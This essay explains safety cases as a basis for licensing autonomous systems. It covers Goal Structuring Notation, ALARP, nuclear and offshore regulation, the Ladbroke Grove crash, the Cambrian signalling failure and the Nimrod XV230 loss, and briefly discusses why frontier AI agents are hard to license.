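# Safety cases as the basis for licensing autonomous systems, from railways to frontier AI agents

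## What is a safety case, and how does a licence rest on one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that wants to operate the system writes the case, and a regulator examines it before deciding whether to give permission. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers now also write safety cases for offshore platforms, military aircraft, healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that rely on machine learning. Since 2024, AI developers and governments have also taken an interest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their policies for managing the risks of their most capable models.

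A safety case, by definition, covers only a particular use in a particular setting. An operator who has shown that a train door is safe on one line, with one kind of platform, has not yet shown that it is safe on another line.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel keeps its radioactive products sealed in, both in normal running and in foreseeable faults. The evidence might be calculations, test results or records from years of operation. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as why particular tests on this fuel are enough to believe it. Without the argument, the reader must guess what the evidence proves.

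### Drawing the argument: a train door

Safety cases are usually drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s using ideas from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. Engineers used it for the safety cases of the Tornado, a military jet, and explained the symbols in an annex that the UK government (2004) has published. The current definition, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC, 2021), has six kinds of element and two kinds of arrow. The table applies them to an invented example, an automated train door that must not open between stations.

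| Element | Shape | Entry for the train door |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (the top claim) | Rectangle | G1: The automatic system opens no passenger door while the train is between stations |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | C1: Model A trains on Line 1; a train is "between stations" if any of its doors lies beyond a platform |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | S1: Argue over each way in which the system could open a door wrongly |
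| Assumption | Oval marked A | A1: The hazard study found every credible way |
| Justification | Oval marked J | J1: The railway uses the same method of argument for its other door equipment |
| Goal (a sub-claim) | Rectangle | G2: The controller sends no "open" signal unless the speed sensor reads zero and a platform beacon is in range |
| Goal (a sub-claim) | Rectangle | G3: A fault inside the controller cannot release the door lock |
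| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Sn1, for G2: Record of 5,000 tests of controller version 2.1 with the train moving, the beacon absent, or both; no "open" signal |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Sn2, for G3: Report on 300 deliberate controller faults; the lock held every time |

Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to its support, leading from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and then to the two test records. Hollow-headed arrows attach the context, the assumption and the justification. The arrows must never form a loop, since a claim cannot support itself. Engineers put a small hollow diamond beneath any claim they have deliberately left without support for now.

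Suppose a train brakes on wet leaves, its wheels lock, and it slides until the front carriage passes the end of the platform. The speed sensor reads zero because it counts turns of the wheels. The beacon is still in range, so the controller opens the doors. All 5,000 test results are still valid, and G2 is still true because the controller did what the engineers claimed it would do. But G1 is false, and the mistake is in A1, because the hazard study missed sliding wheels. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim or an argument a *defeater*. The railway could answer this one by adding a second sensor that does not depend on the wheels, along with a new sub-claim and a new test record.

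SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram helps critics see where to challenge the argument, and the 2021 version of GSN added symbols for their objections. ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation, as long as logic and evidence demonstrate safety.

### Rules that prescribe and rules that set a goal

A regulator could have written the train door's design into the rules by requiring every door to have a steel bolt of a stated thickness that engages above 5 km/h. An inspector would then measure the bolt. Such *prescriptive* rules are quick to check and can include lessons from past accidents, but they fit only the designs their drafters had in mind, and an operator who has fitted the bolt has little reason to consider other hazards, such as wet leaves. A *goal-setting* rule states the result, for instance that no passenger falls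 from a moving train, and lets the operator choose the means. The operator must then argue in the safety case that those means work.

Britain moved its offshore oil industry from prescriptive towards goal-setting rules after explosions and fires on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). The regulator would have to accept the case before operations began, and goal-setting regulations on fire, explosion, emergency response and construction would underpin it (*U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, Oil & Gas Journal). The safety case regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators delivered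 214 of the 215 cases on time and the other a day late (*U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, Oil & Gas Journal).

A reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England in 1957 exposed the need for nuclear licensing, and Parliament made a licence compulsory for most nuclear installations in the early 1960s. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 is still the basis of the system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* explains to inspectors that most licence conditions set goals and leave the specifics to the licensee.

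Goal-setting leaves less freedom than the name suggests. The law makes a *duty holder*, usually the company that operates a system, responsible for its safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects duty holders to follow recognised good practice where it exists. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guidance for its staff, states that a duty holder who wants to do something else must show that it controls the risk at least as well. A new technology may have no good practice to follow. The duty holder then has to argue from first principles, so the safety case has more to prove, and the regulator has little to compare it with.

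### How safe is safe enough?

HSE distinguishes between hazard and risk. A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For the train, an open door at speed is the hazard, and the risk depends on how often that happens and how badly it hurts people. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the locks, sensors and procedures are in place, and it is never zero while the railway is running.

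British law requires duty holders to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. A duty holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

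In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an operator adopts a precaution when the money value of the harm it averts is greater than its cost. Under ALARP, the operator must adopt the precaution unless its cost is more than k times that value, where k is some number above 1 that marks gross disproportion. If the second speed sensor costs £3 million across the fleet and averts harm worth £2 million, the operator would not fit it under the ordinary rule. ALARP very probably requires it, since a ratio of 1.5 is hard to call gross. HSE publishes no simple formula for k, though it accepts that k should rise with the size of the risk.

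The law doesn't set a value for k either, and the nuclear industry has come to resent this. In March 2026 the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers, and said it intended to finish by the end of the year. Ministers think the vagueness has led to too much caution. They cite ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, compared with the 2.6 millisieverts a year that the average person in the UK receives from all sources. An operator and a regulator can honestly disagree about whether a risk is ALARP. HSE also accepts that a risk that was as low as reasonably practicable will sometimes lead to harm, so an accident does not by itself prove that the safety case was wrong.

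### From the argument to the licence

The duty holder writes the case, on the principle that whoever creates a risk is responsible for managing it. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* restates this principle. ONR expects the people who will use the case to help prepare it, and now also expects the duty holder to be open about where AI drafted the text or compiled the arguments.

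ONR regards the duty holder as the main user of a safety case and the regulator as a reader, but practice has drifted from this. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended returning safety cases to the duty holder's own use, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The government agreed in its March 2026 paper that safety cases had become excessively detailed and that consultancies wrote them to tick the regulator's boxes. Haddon-Cave (2013) had already made a similar complaint in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech on the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, using the phrase "paper safety" for safety that exists in documents and diagrams but not in the equipment or the people who run it.

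An *independent assessor*, someone outside the team that built the system, then looks for defeaters. The assessor's approval does not transfer legal responsibility. On British offshore installations, an independent competent person checks the safety-critical equipment but has no duties under the safety case regulations, according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. The installation's operator or owner remains responsible for running a proper checking scheme.

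In nuclear licensing, the regulator licenses an organisation to take charge of a site before most of the safety case exists, then uses later safety cases to decide what the licensee may do there. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant needs a report justifying the site and an organisation capable of managing it, but not yet the report that justifies building the reactor. ONR then sets hold points, typically before the first structural concrete is poured, before nuclear fuel comes onto the site and before the reactor's first chain reaction. At each hold point, the licensee submits a safety case for the next step and waits for ONR to find it adequate.

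The licence comes with conditions. ONR's standard set has 36, and breaking one is an offence, as HSE explained in *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* when it was the nuclear regulator. Many concern the organisation more than the machine, such as those on training, records and the internal safety committee. An organisation's standing procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk make up its *safety management system*. ONR may want to see the applicant rehearse these procedures for a period of "shadow working", as if the licence were already in force.

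Once the plant runs, ONR's inspectors oversee it, and the licensee reviews the whole safety case periodically, normally at least every ten years. Changes between reviews also need control. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* defines modifications to include replacements, repairs, new ways of operating and alterations to the safety case itself. Not every change goes back to the regulator. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, for example, certain revisions can become part of an accepted safety case without fresh acceptance.

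ONR can also vary or revoke a licence. In practice the licensee usually starts that process, often because it has finished cleaning up part of the site. For a plant in mid-life, ONR is more likely to refuse permission at a hold point, which stops the next activity but leaves the licence in force.

### Who answers for the system

Nuclear licensing is a strong form of what can be called *authorisation with accountability*, in which a regulator permits a named body to operate a system, and that body answers for the system's conduct and can lose the permission. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only a body corporate can hold a site licence, and it cannot transfer the licence. A company that wants to take over a reactor must apply for its own licence, and ONR assesses the company's competence even though the reactor has not changed. Licensees must also report any change of 5% or more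 in their ownership or control.

The operator of a nuclear site is strictly liable for injury and damage from a nuclear accident, so victims need not prove carelessness. It must hold insurance or other funds to meet claims for up to 30 years afterwards. Losing the licence does not end the operator's responsibility, which normally lasts until nothing on the site presents a danger from radiation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can keep issuing directions until then. Laws on driverless vehicles also tie permission to a responsible company, though the hazard there moves about on public roads.

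### Frontier AI models and agents

A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can take many steps without a person approving each one.

Feakins and his co-authors think that most work on safety cases for such models starts too late. It concentrates on deployment, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it shows no dangerous behaviour. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the argument for its safety. They want the safety case to begin with the first design choices and continue until the system goes out of service.

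For an agent, keeping the safety case valid after licensing is harder than making it in the first place. A regulator licenses a described system in a described setting, which for the train door was controller version 2.1 on Line 1. With an agent, both may change. Its developer can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. Its user can connect it to a calendar one day and a company's payment system the next, then give it work that nobody had in mind during testing. The original test records would still be accurate, just as the records of the 5,000 door tests were when the rails were wet, but the regulator might learn very little from them about the agent now in use.

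A system that changes can still be licensed. Reactors change too, and nuclear regulators require the licensee to identify each modification, assess its significance and, if it is significant enough, make the safety case again before going ahead. This depends on changes being slow and passing through one organisation. An agent can change quickly, and some of the changes come from its users, who hold no licence and have not made a safety case.

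## How have railways used safety cases, and where did they fall short?

Until 1994 one state corporation, British Rail, owned Britain's track, ran its trains and was responsible for both. Under privatisation, a new company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals in April 1994, and other companies were to run the trains. Railtrack and the train operators could then each create dangers that the other had to control. Ministers responded by requiring each company to write a safety case. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February and gave existing operations two years to comply.

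### Who accepted whose case

The regulations arranged the companies in a chain, with HSE at the top.

| Company writing the safety case | Who had to accept it |
|---|---|
| Company controlling the track and signals (Railtrack, on most lines) | HSE |
| Train operator on another company's track | The company controlling that track, at least 28 days before trains ran |
| Track company running its own trains | HSE |
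| Station operator | The track company, if it owned the station and controlled all the track serving it; otherwise HSE, after hearing the track company's views |

Railtrack could not accept anyone else's safety case until HSE had accepted Railtrack's own. If Railtrack refused an operator's case, the operator had 28 days to take the case to the Secretary of State. An unreasonable delay counted as a refusal.

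HSE had to be satisfied with how a safety case covered health and safety as a whole, while Railtrack only had to be satisfied that the operator's procedures would allow Railtrack to meet its own legal duties. HSE received a copy of each case that Railtrack accepted, but nobody outside a train company had to accept the parts of its case that didn't affect Railtrack. Railtrack also made its money by charging these operators to use its track.

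The required contents were mostly about the organisation. A company had to describe its operation and equipment and report the significant findings of its risk assessment. It also had to show that it had adequate arrangements for training staff, investigating dangerous incidents and passing safety information to other operators. Once the case was accepted, the company had a legal duty to follow the procedures in it. The company had to review the whole case at least every three years, and any revision that materially changed it had to be accepted again, unless the track company confirmed that the change did not affect its own duties.

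### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service leaving London's Paddington station passed signal SN109 at red and ran into a Great Western express at Ladbroke Grove. The collision and the fire that followed killed 31 people and injured more than 400. Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years. Overhead electrical equipment partly hid the signal from approaching trains, and the Thames Trains driver, Michael Hodder, had qualified about two weeks earlier.

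Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. He found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack to respond to two earlier cases of trains passing red signals, The Independent reported. Railtrack had many groups working on similar issues, which caused confusion. Its staff also didn't appreciate how much infrastructure defects could contribute to a driver passing a red signal. Cullen criticised Thames Trains for its driver training and for removing the emergency hammers from its carriages.

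Most of these failings were in areas that the 1994 regulations required the companies to cover in their safety cases, such as investigating incidents, sharing information and keeping staff competent. Someone at HSE reading the safety case could find Railtrack's procedure for investigating a signal adequate without learning whether anyone had used it on SN109. Eight trains had passed that signal at red, which undermined any claim that drivers could reliably see and obey it. Railtrack had records of these incidents but tended to blame the driver.

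Cullen did not recommend giving up safety cases. Regulations made in 2000, before he reported, had moved the decision on train operators' cases from Railtrack to HSE. Railtrack could still make a recommendation, and HSE had to give reasons for departing from it. Cullen also called for an independent body to investigate railway accidents, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) began work in 2005.

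### From safety cases to safety certificates

Britain replaced the railway safety case in 2006, mainly because of European law. The EU's Railway Safety Directive of 2004 required train operators to hold a safety certificate and track companies to hold a safety authorisation, both based on a safety management system. Britain implemented the directive through *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, known as ROGS. Since 30 September 2006, anyone running a train on the main line has needed both a working safety management system and a current certificate. Responsibility for rail safety moved from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), in the same year.

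A safety management system under ROGS must describe who is responsible for what, how managers at each level keep control, and how staff take part. The regulator asks whether the company can find and control its risks. Under a safety case regime, the regulator also asks why the particular operation is safe. The move from safety cases to ROGS was a smaller change than this suggests, because the 1994 safety cases already largely described management systems.

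ROGS simplified the rules for railways. According to ORR's guide, it replaced three sets of regulations, which covered safety cases, safety-critical work and the approval of new works and equipment. A certificate in a common European form also suited companies that might want to run trains in several countries. Tramways and heritage lines had to manage safety on similar principles but were exempt from the full certification process.

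Under ROGS, railway operators no longer had to set out a safety case for their whole operation and have someone else accept it. The regulations also ended the old statutory approval of works and equipment. Companies instead appoint an independent competent person to verify the safety of certain new or altered equipment. Safety therefore depends more on the quality of each company's own system, and the companies' systems had failed at Ladbroke Grove. For changes that count as significant under a European test, an independent body also assesses how the company has managed the risk.

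### Safety cases for signalling equipment

A certificate for a train company doesn't establish that a signalling computer works. For that, the industry still uses safety cases, under the European standard EN 50129. The standard has three categories, according to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019):

- A *generic product* safety case covers a reusable component, wherever a railway might install it.
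- A *generic application* safety case covers a set of components working together for one type of use.
- A *specific application* safety case covers one installation, with separate parts for its design and its physical implementation.

For the train door in the previous section, the supplier would write a product case for controller version 2.1. An application case would cover the controller together with the speed sensor, the beacon and the lock. The specific case would cover the trains and platforms of Line 1. The layers save work, since a second railway can reuse the product case. Reuse is also dangerous because the product case holds only under stated conditions, and somebody has to check that the new railway meets them.

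The *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure, determines how good the evidence must be. EN 50129 sorts these rates into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). SIL 4, the most demanding, covers rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for each function. The lower rate is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. SIL 2 covers rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶.

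The specification for the European Train Control System, which supervises train speeds on the Cambrian lines in Wales, allows at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour per train, where a failure means letting a train exceed the safe speed or distance that the system has received. At that maximum rate, a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would average one such failure every hundred years.

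No one can run a test for that long. Software also doesn't wear out at random as a relay does. Every copy contains the same mistakes, which may have no effect until particular conditions arise, and engineers can't test every combination of inputs to a complex program. A companion standard, EN 50128, therefore prescribes how to develop the software. Engineers turn the railway's needs into system requirements, then software requirements, then a design and finally code. They check each step against the one before, and afterwards test the finished code against each earlier stage. A SIL 4 label on software means that its developers followed the most demanding version of this process, not that anyone has measured how often the software fails.

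### The night the speed limits disappeared

The Cambrian lines were Britain's pilot for signalling without lineside signals. Since 2011, a computer at Machynlleth called the radio block centre has sent each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits, which appear on a screen in the cab. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a separate terminal, and a server passes them to the radio block centre, which includes them in its messages to trains. In October 2017 there were seven temporary restrictions, all on the coast line. They slowed trains near level crossings so that people had time to see a train coming as they crossed.

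Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, a train sent a request for a stretch of track that it had already released and that the system had given to another train. The radio block centre restarted, as its programmers intended for this kind of conflict. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. The computer kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart but temporary ones in memory that does not, so the server had to send the temporary limits again after each restart.

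This time the server sent nothing to the radio block centre because one part of its program, the "Operation thread", had stopped, probably because of a corrupted entry in the server's database. This thread supplied the restrictions to the radio block centre and processed the information coming back, which was used to update the signallers' terminal with the restrictions the centre actually held. With the thread stopped, the terminal went on showing the restrictions from before the restart, marked with green flags to indicate they were in force. No alarm sounded because the programs that handled communication on either side of the thread were still running.

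The signallers compared the screen with a printed list of restrictions, as their instructions required. Everything matched and the button to resume service was active, so they pressed it. Normally the flags turn red, vanish and come back one at a time. The one visible clue to the failure was that they all came back together, already green, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for that.

The next morning, three trains ran over the line and their drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02 a fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at roughly 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the cab display. Nobody was hurt, but RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, called the events "potentially dangerous".

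Engineers restoring the service deleted the database and let the event logs be overwritten, so RAIB could not prove that corruption had started the failure. The evidence that the thread stopped is much stronger. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), built a laboratory replica and deliberately stopped the thread. The replica behaved as the real system had, and no other failure the engineers tried matched the evidence.

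### How the approval missed it

The speed limits had to meet SIL 4, but Ansaldo had designed the server only to SIL 2 and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. In simplified form, if the server fails dangerously at a rate λ, and the signallers miss the failure with probability m, undetected failures occur at a rate of λ × m. With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the top of the SIL 2 band, m must be below one in a hundred to reach the SIL 4 band. That is plausible if the signallers' screen gets its information independently. But when the fault that loses the speed limits also freezes the screen, m is close to 1, however careful the signallers are.

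Ansaldo's designers meant the check to be independent, but neither the software specification nor the system requirements it was based on called for separate data paths. Engineers in France wrote the specification for colleagues in Spain, who were adapting a product from the Madrid to Lerida high-speed line. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know that separate paths were necessary.

The hazard analysis came close to finding the problem, as it produced a safety requirement that the data on the terminal must always agree with the data in the server and the radio block centre. Ansaldo's records linked this requirement to validation test 27, so the chain from hazard to evidence appeared complete. But the test would not have shown whether the requirement held when a thread failed, and Ansaldo could not produce a theoretical analysis of that failure either.

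There was also no product safety case for the server. Ansaldo relied on its work for a French high-speed line, the LGV Est, and on an analysis of the differences between the two projects. Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, countersigned Ansaldo's safety report for the Cambrian project, which stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that the French design was unfinished. The French project later moved temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, because maintenance staff rather than signallers used the terminal on that line and calling on them to check it after every restart would have been awkward. The change incidentally removed the weakness that remained in Wales. Ansaldo could have made the same change to the Cambrian system, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

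The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an observation in its most serious category because it had not seen an independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that its French client, the state railway SNCF, had not asked for a product safety case, and sent SNCF's review of a document on the whole French system. Lloyd's Register Rail took the review as proof of an independent assessment with no significant issues outstanding, and closed the observation. The review dated from before the French system entered service, so it could not cover the later change to the memory.

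Network Rail's review panel then accepted the safety case. RAIB judged that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the server's requirements rigorously. Network Rail had hired specialists and set up expert review groups, but had not asked either those groups or the independent assessor to examine the requirements critically. The body that checked the signalling against European technical rules had no duty to examine the server closely, which those rules did not cover.

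RAIB concluded that a product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw if the companies had followed the process rigorously. Hitachi says such a case was not possible because the server used commercially available hardware and software. RAIB's argument is plausible, since a product case would have had to state what the server could be trusted to do on its own. But the conclusion depends heavily on the companies' rigour, because engineers who did not know that the screen needed its own data path could have written a product case with the same omission.

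Repairs took a long time. At first, staff re-entered all restrictions by hand after a restart and sent a test train to confirm them. Later they used a second restart and an independent check of the data log. ORR (2020) recorded that Hitachi had acted on the recommendation to review its safety processes, and ORR (2021) recorded the same for a procedure to preserve data after failures. Stewart (2023), writing for ORR, closed the recommendation on Network Rail's duties as a client. Stewart (2024) closed the recommendation for a technical fix in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

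### What railways had in their favour

Railways are a fairly easy setting for a safety case. The routes are fixed, so Network Rail could list every temporary restriction on the Cambrian lines and drive a train through each one to check the cab display. Railways can also usually fail safely, because the radio block centre can withhold permission to move. On the day of the incident, staff kept trains running with spoken and written instructions.

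Railway equipment also changes slowly, which gives assessors time to study a particular version. The Cambrian approval went wrong over a component borrowed from a project that was still changing, so assessors lacked this advantage. Companies that build AI agents on another developer's model would routinely face the same problem.

Long operating records help less than one might expect in ruling out rare faults. At 10 restarts a year, the radio block centre would have restarted about 65 times between its full commissioning in March 2011 and the incident. A fault that occurs in one restart in a hundred has roughly an even chance of never appearing in 65 restarts. Logs from the previous restart, on 27 September 2017, show that every speed restriction reached the radio block centre correctly.

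## Why did a military safety case miss the danger that destroyed an aircraft?

The Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, had flown with the Royal Air Force (RAF) since 1969. On 2 September 2006 one of the fleet, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy fire was not the cause. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

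The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is still the best-known account of a safety case that failed.

### How the fire started

XV230 had just taken on fuel from a tanker aircraft. Within 90 seconds, according to Haddon-Cave, the crew received two warnings almost together, for fire in the bomb bay and for smoke or hydraulic mist in another compartment. The cabin lost pressure within a minute. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

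According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of Haddon-Cave's review, the danger had built up over three rounds of design work. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe for very hot air. In about 1979 its successor, British Aerospace, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct. In about 1989 British Aerospace made the equipment for refuelling in flight permanent. The duct, which could reach 400 degrees, ran through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank.

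Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling. Fuel escaped through a relief valve ahead of the dry bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again through joints in the skin. A leaking fuel coupling inside the bay was the second most likely source. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, so neither explanation is certain. But if the overflow explanation is right, no part of the aircraft broke, and the valve and the duct both worked as designed, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* points out. Mechanics could have inspected every component and found nothing wrong, so finding the danger required someone to consider how the components affected each other, which is the purpose of a safety case.

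### How the safety case went wrong

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started in 2001. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took four years and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

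Everyone involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. But a long run without trouble could not rule out a rare fault, as with the signalling computer's restarts on the Cambrian lines. The record was also less relevant to the Nimrod of 2005, because the aircraft and its use had changed. The air-conditioning unit and the permanent refuelling equipment were later additions, and the RAF had been flying the fleet much harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

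The safety case also described the aircraft incorrectly. It listed a fire detection and suppression system for the dry bay, which had neither. It described the hot duct as being in use only while the engines were starting, although the duct stayed in use throughout flight to supply the air-conditioning unit. It relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cool, but didn't mention that the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections.

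The safety case also put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The review found about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 about one a fortnight on operational aircraft. If the one-in-a-million estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously.

People in the RAF could have corrected much of this. Crews knew when the duct was hot, and mechanics knew how often the couplings leaked. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could come out of the relief valve during refuelling and get back inside the fuselage. But *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

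### Hazard H73

BAE Systems identified the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73. But the company left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had added only a vague recommendation that somebody do further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation. QinetiQ's representatives had not read any of BAE Systems' reports, and the project team had not read them carefully.

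The project team then decided what to do about the unfinished hazards, and rated H73 "Tolerable". Even a catastrophic fire can look acceptable if its probability is low enough. Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later said they had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher, which would have triggered further action. The figure of one leak in a million hours would have made the lower grade easier to believe.

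In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. This was one more chance to reassess the danger, but Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case, which was still unfinished.

### Who was to blame

Haddon-Cave blamed each of the three organisations and named ten individuals. BAE Systems planned the work badly, rushed it and misled its customer. The project team put a fairly junior person in charge without proper supervision, ignored its own safety plan and failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and signed off work it hadn't checked.

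Three organisations were supposed to check H73, but each relied on the others. The project team trusted BAE Systems because it had built the aircraft, and was reassured by QinetiQ's involvement. QinetiQ went along with a customer who seemed satisfied. An assessor who signs without reading is worse than no assessor, because the signature gives everyone else a reason to stop checking.

The review also looked at decisions higher up in the MOD. After a defence review in 1998, the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while the RAF was flying more operations. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious officers once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget. The MOD had also kept the Nimrod in service because its replacement was late. Without that delay, XV230 would probably not have been flying in 2006.

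Haddon-Cave concluded, with hindsight, that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. A careful team might still have missed the route the fuel took along the fuselage, but it did not need to foresee that route. Any one of three facts was enough to justify a closer look at a 400-degree pipe: H73 was already on the list, the bay visibly had no extinguisher, and couplings were leaking every couple of weeks.

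### Paper safety and the "risk case"

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod safety case was a severe example of a common problem, which he called "paper safety". He listed twelve faults he had found in military safety cases generally.

| Fault | In practice |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Repetitive detail, often there to justify the consultant's invoice |
| Obscure language | Text that its readers struggled to understand |
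| Wood for the trees | As much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones |
| Archaeology | Old design papers dug up in place of fresh analysis |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft |
| No operator input | Little or no contribution from crews and mechanics |
| Disproportionate cost | Spending out of scale with the risk |
| Ignoring age | An account of the aircraft as designed, without wear |
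| Compliance only | A standard format, filled in to satisfy the rules |
| Audits of process | Checks on how people produced the case, rather than on whether it was right |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | A search for proof of safety instead of for ways the aircraft could be unsafe |
| Not a living document | A case left on the shelf; the Nimrod's was fully accessible from a single computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site |

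Few of these complaints were new. A senior railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that using outside consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective. A former inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The self-fulfilling prophecy is the hardest fault to cure, since a safety case by definition argues for a conclusion. Researchers have since studied this as a form of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. Haddon-Cave warned that Goal Structuring Notation can encourage it, because the author draws the top claim first and then looks for support to put underneath. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had already described a related trap, in which a diagram contains the claim that engineers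 have dealt with every identified hazard and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the record is much less tidy.

Haddon-Cave proposed to keep the method but call the result a "risk case". It would aim to give reasonable confirmation that people were managing the risks to the ALARP standard. Each aircraft would have one concise risk case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for crews and mechanics. He summed up the style he wanted as SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

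The new name would not have saved XV230, because the project team was already judging risk when it rated H73 "Tolerable", and it judged wrongly. The proposal to involve the people who flew and repaired the aircraft was much more useful, because they had the facts that the safety case lacked.

*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December, recorded that the MOD accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The name "risk case" did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual uses "Air System Safety Case" instead. The manual keeps the definition in Defence Standard 00-56, the MOD's standard for safety management, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case".

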